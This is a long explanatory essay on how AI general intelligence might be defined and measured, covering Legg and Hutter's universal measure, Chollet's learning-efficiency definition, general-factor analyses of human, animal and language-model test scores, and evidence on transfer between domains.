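Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding an environment's complexity requires finding the shortest program that reproduces it. Whenever you stop to check, some shorter candidates will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that calculations can only approach the true value over time, which makes the formula hard to turn into a practical test.

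This is a serious problem for measuring a particular AI, but a smaller one for whether the concept makes sense. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to that of a random sequence, which is exact even though no test can prove that a given sequence meets it. Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly across every computable environment. But Υ can be a useful scale even if nothing reaches the end of it, just as physicists measure temperature from absolute zero although no object can be cooled to it.

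A deeper difficulty is the choice of reference machine, the computer or programming language in which we measure the length of programs. If a language had a three-bit command that meant "the game of chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments, with a weight of 1/8, and Deep Blue would look very intelligent.

Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine would matter little. A program written for one machine will run on another if you add a translator, so changing machines alters an environment's complexity by no more than the length of the translator. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a 100-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

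Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any fixed way of behaving, such as doing nothing, one can design a reference machine that makes AIXI stick to it unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. In the case of doing nothing, a very short program on this machine describes a world that is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but that never gives reward again once it does anything else. AIXI considers that world very likely, so it does nothing. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that acting would not have ended its rewards.

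In this way AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score by the standard of another machine. By the standard of a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. In one example, such an AIXI correctly predicts only every third digit of a sequence of zeros and ones, whereas tossing a coin would get half right.

A bad starting assumption does much less harm to a system that only predicts. The system finds out what came next whatever it predicted, so the assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so one remedy is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that tries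 everything may fall into traps it can't escape.

They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and most people would agree, but so far nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the machine's programs translate easily into those of some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard. Like the weights on the eight houses, the choice of machine is an inductive bias, and we can't determine from mathematics alone which one suits our world.

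*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights given to those environments. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues offer some support for the razor, since real data tend to follow short rules, but they don't support any exact set of weights.

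Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score on their measure, because much of the human brain is devoted to processing signals from human senses. They suggested that some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people do. In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general at all.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

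"We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," LeCun said on a podcast, according to The Decoder. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck". Good play requires searching through a large tree of moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory for it. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

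Hassabis replied that brains are "extremely general", and that both the human brain and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A universal Turing machine can run any program. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, doesn't play perfectly, because his time and memory are limited. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

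Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 that they were not confusing general with universal intelligence, because in their view humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. They add that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily.

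The chess example shows only that people are far from the best possible chess players. How well a system does at one task is separate from how many tasks it can learn, and a mediocre player of a thousand games is more general than a perfect player of one. People may be poor at searching through chess moves, but they wrote the software that searches better.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to Chollet calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction in terms. Their objection assumes that "general" means covering everything. People normally use the word to mean covering a wide range, and it is reasonable to ask how wide that range is.

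### Computing anything in principle

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't settle the question either. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, but nobody thinks such computers were generally intelligent, because people had to write their programs.

Learning means finding the right program, and universality doesn't help much with that. In the house with three lamps, a universal machine can represent all eight possibilities, but after seeing two lamps light, it still needs a reason to prefer house 1 to house 2. Hassabis's claim about what the architecture can learn is easier to defend with unlimited data, because you can eventually try the third lamp. But a system that has to see every case before it gets them right isn't showing much intelligence.

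Time is a further obstacle to a mathematical definition. A computer could in theory play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. A brain and a chess program may both be able to play perfectly given unlimited time, so what they could do without a time limit can't explain why one beats the other when time is limited.

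The claim that humans can handle only a tiny share of problems has a similar weakness. LeCun likes to use the example of the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A yes/no task, such as telling whether there is a cat in view, assigns an answer to every pattern, so the number of possible tasks is

2^(2^1,000,000).

The exponent alone has more than 300,000 digits. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if each could store a million bits, the number of possible brain states would be 2 to the power of a number with only 21 digits. So LeCun is right that a brain can perform almost none of the possible tasks.

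However, almost all of these tasks consist of arbitrary answers to random patterns. Counting them all equally repeats the equal weighting of the no-free-lunch theorem. The share is practically zero for a mouse, a person, and any superintelligence that anyone could build, so we can't use it to judge which of them is more general. The machine that LeCun and his co-authors want to build would also fail this test.

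Both arguments therefore leave a practical question open: how many of the problems that matter to people can a system learn to solve with the time, memory and data it actually has? Hassabis's examples of chess and aircraft are better evidence on this than his theory, because they show people learning to solve problems far outside the range their ancestors faced.

The two sides are closest on "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to AGI. A machine with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any useful task, though Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful. They want researchers to judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which they consider more practical than testing an endless list of skills.

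Speed of learning is a sensible thing to measure, but a fair comparison has to take account of what each learner knew at the start, as Chollet's definition does. A Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese faster than a Japanese speaker can without being more intelligent, because she already knows most of it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's full definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills uses a good deal of notation, but its core is roughly

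intelligence = average over a range of tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

"Prior knowledge" is the useful information about the task that the system had before practising, and "experience" is what it learned from during practice. "Difficulty of generalising" is how far the test goes beyond the practice. If the test contains only cases the system has already met, the difficulty is zero and success doesn't count.

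He divides by knowledge and experience because developers can increase a program's skill by giving it more data. Suppose a test consists of multiplying two whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, so there are a million possible questions. A program that only stores questions with their answers will score 90% once its makers have given it 900,000 of them. A child who has learned long multiplication from 50 worked examples, and who sometimes makes mistakes, might also score 90%.

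The test scores are identical, but the child used 18,000 times fewer examples. She can also multiply 2,314 by 4,805, which the program can't do. Its makers could add that answer and keep adding others for as long as their money lasted. The program's score would keep rising, but it would get no better at working out answers it hadn't stored.

Developers can also build the skill in directly. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without having seen any examples. If we divided only by experience, it would seem infinitely intelligent. The term for prior knowledge prevents this, because the engineers built the whole method into the calculator.

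This definition fits the ordinary idea of a quick learner, and it answers Robbins's question, "Smarter at what?", by requiring a list of tasks. It is also much closer to being testable than AIXI. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems fair, since an old judge who learns slowly but decides difficult cases well has something that most people would call intelligence, and Chollet would class much of it as skill.

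The hard part in practice is measuring what a system already knows. Chollet's exact definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it. It also isn't obvious how to treat a language model. Suppose one learns a new card game from a single page of rules. It had already read trillions of words, including the rules of many other card games. A child who learns the same game also has a head start, because she can already count and add, and evolution has given her a brain that learns such things easily.

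Chollet's practical solution is to set puzzles that require only basic prior knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, and to keep the test puzzles secret so that developers can't prepare for them. This series of tests is called ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

The risk is that developers will then use heavy training to gain skill at this type of puzzle too, for instance by generating millions of similar ones for practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern, that such a benchmark may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's definition covers any range of tasks, so this objection applies more to the test than to the definition.

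For many purposes, how a machine acquired its skills doesn't matter. A hospital that wants X-rays read accurately need not care whether the program learned from a thousand examples or ten million. Learning efficiency matters where nobody can supply enough training data, as in Pinker's example of curing cancer.

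## Whether abilities rise and fall together

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. For example, someone who knows your vocabulary can make a fair guess at how well you would do at spatial puzzles, which would be impossible if mental skills were completely separate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and cultures. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical variable that best summarises these positive correlations.

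A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise in exact step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that two mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 among people. Pinker and Alexander both accept that *g* is real in people but disagree about what it implies for machines.

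### Calculating a general factor

Suppose many people take four tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial puzzles and memory, and scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.5. We rescale the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4.

We now want one number per person that captures as much of this variance as possible. Since the four tests are on an equal footing here, the best choice gives them equal weights:

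composite = ½ × (vocabulary + arithmetic + spatial + memory).

The weights are ½ because their squares must add up to 1. Otherwise we could increase the variance just by using larger weights. The tests themselves contribute 4 to the variance of the sum in brackets. Each of the four tests also pairs with three others, so the correlations add 12 × 0.5 = 6, for a total of 10. Multiplying the sum by ½ divides its variance by 4, giving 2.5. The composite, which statisticians call the *first component*, therefore accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the total variance.

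For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*.

The formula gives 25% even for four unrelated tests, so a first component always exists and only its size is informative. Factor analysis, a related method, leaves out the variation specific to each test and would give 50% in the earlier example, so percentages from the two methods aren't quite comparable. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

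Human *g* is nearly the same whichever set of tests is used to measure it. Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, health and performance at work. He also distinguishes this well-established statistic from the idea that one mental capacity causes it, which is still in dispute.

### The same correlations without a general ability

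The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. The mind could, for example, consist of 1,000 small, independent abilities, so someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test would draw on 500 of them at random, and a person's score would be the sum of those 500.

Two such tests share about 250 small abilities. Half of what determines one score therefore also determines the other, and the correlation is 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. Every pair of tests has this correlation, so the first component of four tests again accounts for 62.5% of the variance. A psychologist who saw only the scores could not tell this population from one in which a single capacity causes all the correlations.

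In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they draw on many of the same small abilities, so it supports separate skills less than is sometimes claimed. If each test drew on only 50 of the 1,000 abilities, two tests would share two or three of them and correlate at about 0.05. To match the correlations seen in people, each ability must contribute to a large share of all tests. The model therefore doesn't support Pinker's argument, which requires methods that seldom serve more than one goal.

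Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Each ability grows towards its own limit, and the limits are independent of one another, but progress in one ability helps the others along. A child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic book, for example, and a child who is good at arithmetic gets more out of a book about the planets. When growth stops, each ability has reached

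level = own limit + *c* × (sum of the other abilities' levels),

where *c* is the strength of the help. With four abilities whose limits vary equally, a *c* of 0.16 produces correlations of 0.5, and so the same 62.5%. Nothing general was there at the start, yet the abilities of adults rise and fall together.

These explanations predict different effects when someone improves a single skill. In Thomson's model, practice helps with other tasks that use the same small abilities, while in the mutualism model it gradually helps neighbouring skills grow. Test scores from a single moment can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how people's abilities developed.

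### Whether *g* can be extrapolated

In the first exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how cars move. He thinks *g* adds up many traits that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. In the second exchange, he compared it to the total score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers also tend to be better fencers and shooters, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody develops new technology by imagining a superathlete.

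He was answering the writer Sarah Constantin, who had asked why, if *g* measures something real enough to correlate with brain features, it should stop making sense just above the level of the smartest person who has ever lived.

The horsepower comparison doesn't help Pinker's argument much, because engineers extrapolate horsepower all the time. The largest ships' engines produce about 100,000 horsepower, a thousand times as much as a small car's, and horsepower measures the same thing in both cases. A more powerful engine also improves a car's acceleration, towing and hill-climbing.

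But horsepower has a unit, a fixed amount of work per second, whereas an IQ score only gives a person's position among other people. A score of 160 means that roughly one person in 30,000 does as well. A score of 200 would mean one in tens of billions, which is more people than there are to define the scale. Aaronson's alternative was a machine that is to John von Neumann as von Neumann was to an average person, which conveys the idea, but nobody can measure it.

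Pinker wrote on Aaronson's blog that if superintelligence meant a very high score on IQ tests, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall far longer strings of digits than any person. Psychologists include digit memory in IQ tests because people who do well at it tend to do well at other mental tasks, but a program written to store digits has no other abilities. Researchers therefore have to check that these correlations exist in machines before they infer a general ability from a machine's test scores.

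### Mice, monkeys and ravens

Alexander argues that *g* is not unique to humans. In his letter to Pinker, he cites work on rats, a study of primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and a study by MacLean and colleagues that he says extends a similar finding to birds. He writes that all of them confirm a general factor of cognition across animal species.

The 2011 primate study supports him fairly well. Simon Reader and his colleagues searched the scientific literature on 62 species for reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, learning from others and deception, rather than testing animals themselves. They adjusted for some species being studied more than others. One factor accounted for about 65% of the variance between species. This partly answers Pinker's objection that *g* describes only the narrow range that humans occupy, because lemurs and chimpanzees differ much more than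 any two healthy people do.

MacLean's 2014 study covered 36 species but used only two tasks, both measuring self-control. In one, an animal sees food inside a clear tube and has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. Species with larger brains did better, but two tasks of one kind can't reveal a general factor of cognition. Two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens do about as well on the tube task as great apes, despite having much smaller brains. Alexander's suggestion that the number of neurons matters more than brain size could explain this, since birds' neurons are tightly packed.

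These findings concern differences between species. Human *g* comes from differences within a species, and at that level the pattern in animals is weaker. In 2003, Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. By the formula above, an average correlation of only about 0.2 would produce a first component of that size. A later pooled analysis of many animal studies also found an average correlation of around 0.2, compared with nearly 0.5 in people.

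The studies therefore show that abilities rise and fall together in nonhuman brains too, though Alexander claims more than MacLean's results support. The studies don't show whether this pattern comes from a common cause or from overlapping abilities, as Thomson proposed, and all the subjects' brains evolved from a common ancestor's. Language models don't share that ancestry, so researchers have had to measure them separately.

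### General factors in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people.

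Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had over a thousand questions, which would exhaust a person. Longer tests give less noisy scores and so higher correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests involved pictures or spatial reasoning, and a narrow choice of tests makes any general factor look stronger. The three tests of general knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing.

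Based on theories of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac expected four smaller groupings, including one for reasoning and one for mathematics. They found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. The sets had only 51 and 41 questions, but the result still suggests that tests with similar names may not measure the same thing in a machine.

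In 2023, by contrast, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) also found three useful dimensions in a different set of models, but the first was much larger than the other two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a method inspired by Burnell's on a larger sample and found a single factor. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests.

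| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variance, plus one smaller factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component with about 80%, first three with about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
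| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

The analyses conflict less than they seem to, because factors can correlate with one another. When they do, the same scores can be described by three factors alone or by three factors with a general factor above them. Psychologists describe human abilities in both ways. But Burnell's sample is small for the number of tasks, and the larger samples all point to one dominant dimension.

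Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built this dimension into a widely used measure. Its Capabilities Index, which it launched in October 2025, combines dozens of benchmarks by giving each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. A model's expected score is roughly

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty))),

where *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should get 73% and a model two units above it 88%. The method lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

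The index assumes a single dimension, so its existence isn't evidence for one. Greg Burnham of Epoch examined the assumption in November 2025 by looking for components in the benchmark scores. He found a large general component and a smaller second one, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on it. Models high in Claudiness were good at carrying out tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. A company's priorities can therefore noticeably affect its models' strengths, though much less than overall capability does.

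### More of everything

These results could also come from many separate skills improving at once, as could Alexander's ranking of the GPT models. Newer models are usually bigger, and their developers train them on more data, with better methods and for more purposes.

For example, suppose a company releases four models a year and tests them on French and chess. In the first year, the models score 20 and 20, 20 and 30, 30 and 20, and 30 and 30. Within that year, skill at French doesn't predict skill at chess, so the correlation is zero. The company then works on both skills separately and raises every score by 30 points in the second year and by 30 more in the third. Across all twelve models, the correlation is 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance.

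Height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 12, because older children are taller and know more words. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age. Alexander's main evidence about AI is a comparison from GPT-2 to GPT-6, which is like comparing toddlers with adults. Krakauer points out that correlations between AI abilities are also inflated because models learn from much the same text and developers train with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

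He also divided his models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variance up to early 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after that, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised even while a general factor explained most of the variance. He may be right, but the last figure comes from only four models and the first from three. Four models yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Most of the newest models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, so their scores there differed by little more than noise.

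Better evidence comes from model families, in which a developer trains models of several sizes in the same way and on similar data. Ruan and his colleagues found that, within such families, a model's score on the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. More computing power improves many skills together, without anyone working separately on French or chess, which is what we would observe if the models had a general capability.

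Ilić and Gignac found a cruder version of the same result, a correlation of 0.54 between the number of weights in a model and its position on the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights and more slowly beyond that, so size isn't the only influence.

For pretraining, then, "more of everything" explains the general factor more than it counts against it. The objection is stronger against recent comparisons, because companies now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, such as programming and mathematics. Ruan's model families make plausible Alexander's claim that earlier models gained skills without specific training, but outsiders can't check this for GPT-6, because its developers don't publish what they trained it on.

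### Strong at some things, weak at others

Researchers find a general factor by comparing models with one another, but they can also compare a single model's strengths with its weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) does this using ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a well-educated adult would score 100.

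| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven abilities improved between the two models and none got worse, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, because it could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. A person with the same scores would need constant care. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so today's models may have different weaknesses, but the table still shows how uneven a model's abilities can be.

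The equal weights are a choice, and so is using people as the standard. IQ tests are scaled so that the average person scores 100 on every part, which makes the average person's profile flat by definition. If engineers scaled the tests on language models instead, people would have very uneven profiles, with excellent scores for long-term memory and extremely low scores for multiplying ten-digit numbers at a glance.

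METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares their abilities across domains using a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In July 2025, METR reported that the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on programming, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at the screen. By contrast, a person who can write a program in two hours can usually fill in an online form without difficulty.

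Abilities can also differ within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the agents' estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

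That large gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Watching a training run for signs of trouble may just be easier. Success rates by task length are more informative because they hold human effort roughly constant. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed during those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over.

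The researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' judgement, which is harder to score than code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see this as part of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. A program can automatically reward correct proofs or working code millions of times, but it can't do the same for a wise choice of research topic, whose value may take years to become clear.

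If they are right, the factor analyses cover too narrow a range of abilities. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions with checkable answers, so a model could improve on all of them together and hardly improve at anything else, and the general factor would look as strong as ever. The same caution applies to METR's finding, reported by The Rundown AI, that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. But open-ended work is difficult to measure, so the size of the gap is much less certain than the scores on either side of OpenAI's list.

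The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* draws two sensible conclusions from profiles like these. First, a capable system will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to us, so such failures don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. This is a reply to people who point to chatbots' silly mistakes. Second, an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is no reason to assume broad ability, which agrees with Pinker's point about digit memory.

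### How both can be true

A strong general factor and a very uneven profile may sound incompatible, but they answer different questions. This table gives invented scores for three models of increasing size:

| Model | Translation | Mathematics | Programming | Using a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Medium | 65 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Large | 80 | 65 | 55 | 35 |

In each column, scores rise by 15 points with each step up in model size, so all the correlations are exactly 1 and a single component accounts for 100% of the variance. In each row, the model scores 45 points higher on translation than on using a screen. The general factor doesn't reflect this gap, because calculating it starts by setting every test's average to 0, which removes differences in average score between tests.

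If a person scored 60 on all four tests, the medium model would already beat them at translation, and the large model would beat them at both translation and mathematics. If the trend continued, the next model would overtake the person at programming and the one after that at using a screen. Alexander could therefore be right about the trend even though a sceptic could still point to something that each of these models does badly.

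However, a general factor doesn't guarantee that the weakest skill will catch up. If the last column were 5, 6 and 7 instead of 5, 20 and 35, the correlations would still be exactly 1, because each skill would still rise by a fixed amount from one model to the next. The first component would still explain 100% of the variance. But at one point per model, the score for using a screen would take another 53 models to reach 60. A correlation shows that two skills improve together but doesn't show how fast each one improves.

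Forecasters therefore need the rate of progress in each domain as well as the general factor. In METR's comparison, the horizons for using a screen were far shorter than those for programming but were growing at a similar rate. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the weaker skill would trail the stronger one by two years. No comparable measurement exists for open-ended work, so nobody can yet say whether ability there is a few years behind or hardly improving.

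## Whether learning in one domain helps in another

To test whether learning one skill helps with another, researchers can train a system on one task and measure whether it gets better at a different one. Psychologists call this effect *transfer*. Scores that rise together aren't enough to show it, because a company may have worked on both skills. Transfer is *near* when the two tasks have a lot in common, as Spanish and Portuguese do, and *far* when they have little in common, as chess and algebra do. How much two tasks have in common is a matter of judgement, and researchers often disagree about it.

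Pinker's argument is missing the premise that methods and knowledge for one goal are seldom useful for another. The most direct test of that premise is whether learning transfers between domains. If the premise is true, far transfer, in which learning in one domain helps in a very different one, should be rare.

### Chess, music and memory training

Learning in one domain rarely helps people in another. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises, and summarized their findings in 2017. Many of the experiments seemed to show that the lessons made children better at mathematics or reasoning. But the benefit was largest when the comparison group did nothing special, and shrank to almost nothing when that group took up another new activity. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from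 the novelty of the lessons and the attention the children received.

An analysis found that memory exercises raised children's scores on similar memory tests (near transfer) by nearly half a standard deviation, but raised their scores on other abilities (far transfer) by only about an eighth of one.

Research on chess experts suggests why skill in one domain may not help in another. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of a master's skill consists of recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces, which don't occur in algebra.

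Broader, longer training helps more. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. Schools teach reading and arithmetic, which are useful for many other tasks, whereas knowledge of chess openings is rarely useful outside chess.

Weak far transfer doesn't mean that people lack broad learning ability, as the lawyer who took up carpentry shows.

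### What counts as transfer in a machine

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and beat the strongest existing program in each game. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. The chess network could not play Go, and nothing it had learned about chess helped the Go network. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a learning method can be general, but it provides no evidence that learning one game helps with another.

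A single network that does many tasks is closer to what people mean by a general system, but learning one task may not help it with another. It could store what it learns about French in some of its weights and what it learns about chess in others, as a hard disk stores unrelated files.

To show transfer, researchers need two copies of the same system that differ only in whether they trained on task A. They then test both on task B:

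transfer from A to B = score on B with training on A − score on B without it.

Learning in one domain can hurt performance in another. For instance, a driver who has just moved from France to Britain may look the wrong way at a junction because of a habit that worked well in France.

### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer by how much training data it saved. They trained networks of many sizes to write Python, a programming language. Some networks started untrained, with random weights, and others had already learned to predict ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they calculated how much more Python an untrained network of the same size would have needed to do equally well. If a pretrained network does as well with 10 million words of Python as an untrained one does with 60 million, its pretraining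 was worth 50 million words of Python.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives their formula as

*D*ₜ = *k* × (*D*_F)^α × *N*^β.

*D*ₜ is the amount of data that pretraining saved, *D*_F is the amount of Python the network trained on, *N* is roughly its number of weights, and *k*, α and β are constants that depend on the two kinds of data. For text followed by Python, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38. Pretraining therefore saved about 2.4 times as much data for a network ten times as large, because 10^0.38 ≈ 2.4. Ten times as much Python multiplied the saving by only about 1.5, so pretraining mattered most when Python was scarce.

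The same paper prefers a formula for the error that remains after both stages of training:

error = (*G* + *A* × *p*^(−*a*)) × *f*^(−*b*) + *E*.

Here *p* is one plus the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *E* is the error that no training can remove, and the other letters are constants. Without pretraining, *p* is 1 and the bracket equals *G* + *A*. With unlimited pretraining, the second term disappears and the bracket equals *G*. If *G* is 1 and *A* is 3, unlimited pretraining removes three quarters of the avoidable error, and only examples of the task can remove the rest.

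The disagreement between Pinker and Alexander can be usefully stated in terms of *G*. Pinker should expect *G* to be large compared with *A* for most pairs of domains, while Alexander should expect it to be small. The Python result favours Alexander, but less strongly than it might seem to, because text and Python are more closely related than chess and algebra. Programmers name things in English, and the web contains a lot of advice about programming.

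### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a language model to reason about mathematics makes it better at anything else. They examined more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other domains, and some had got worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains to other domains than models trained by imitation.

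These models also differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward whenever the final answer was correct. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind. The imitation scores come from the better of two versions of that training.

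| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved about equally at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved at everything else, while the one trained by imitation lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

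The column for other reasoning makes transfer look stronger than it was. On one of its four tests, which is about planning, the untrained model scored only 10.7, while every trained version scored between 65 and 70. Such a large gain from every training method suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Without the planning test, the average is 36.6 for the untrained model, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Reinforcement learning still adds nearly ten points on average, and eleven in programming, but imitation adds almost nothing.

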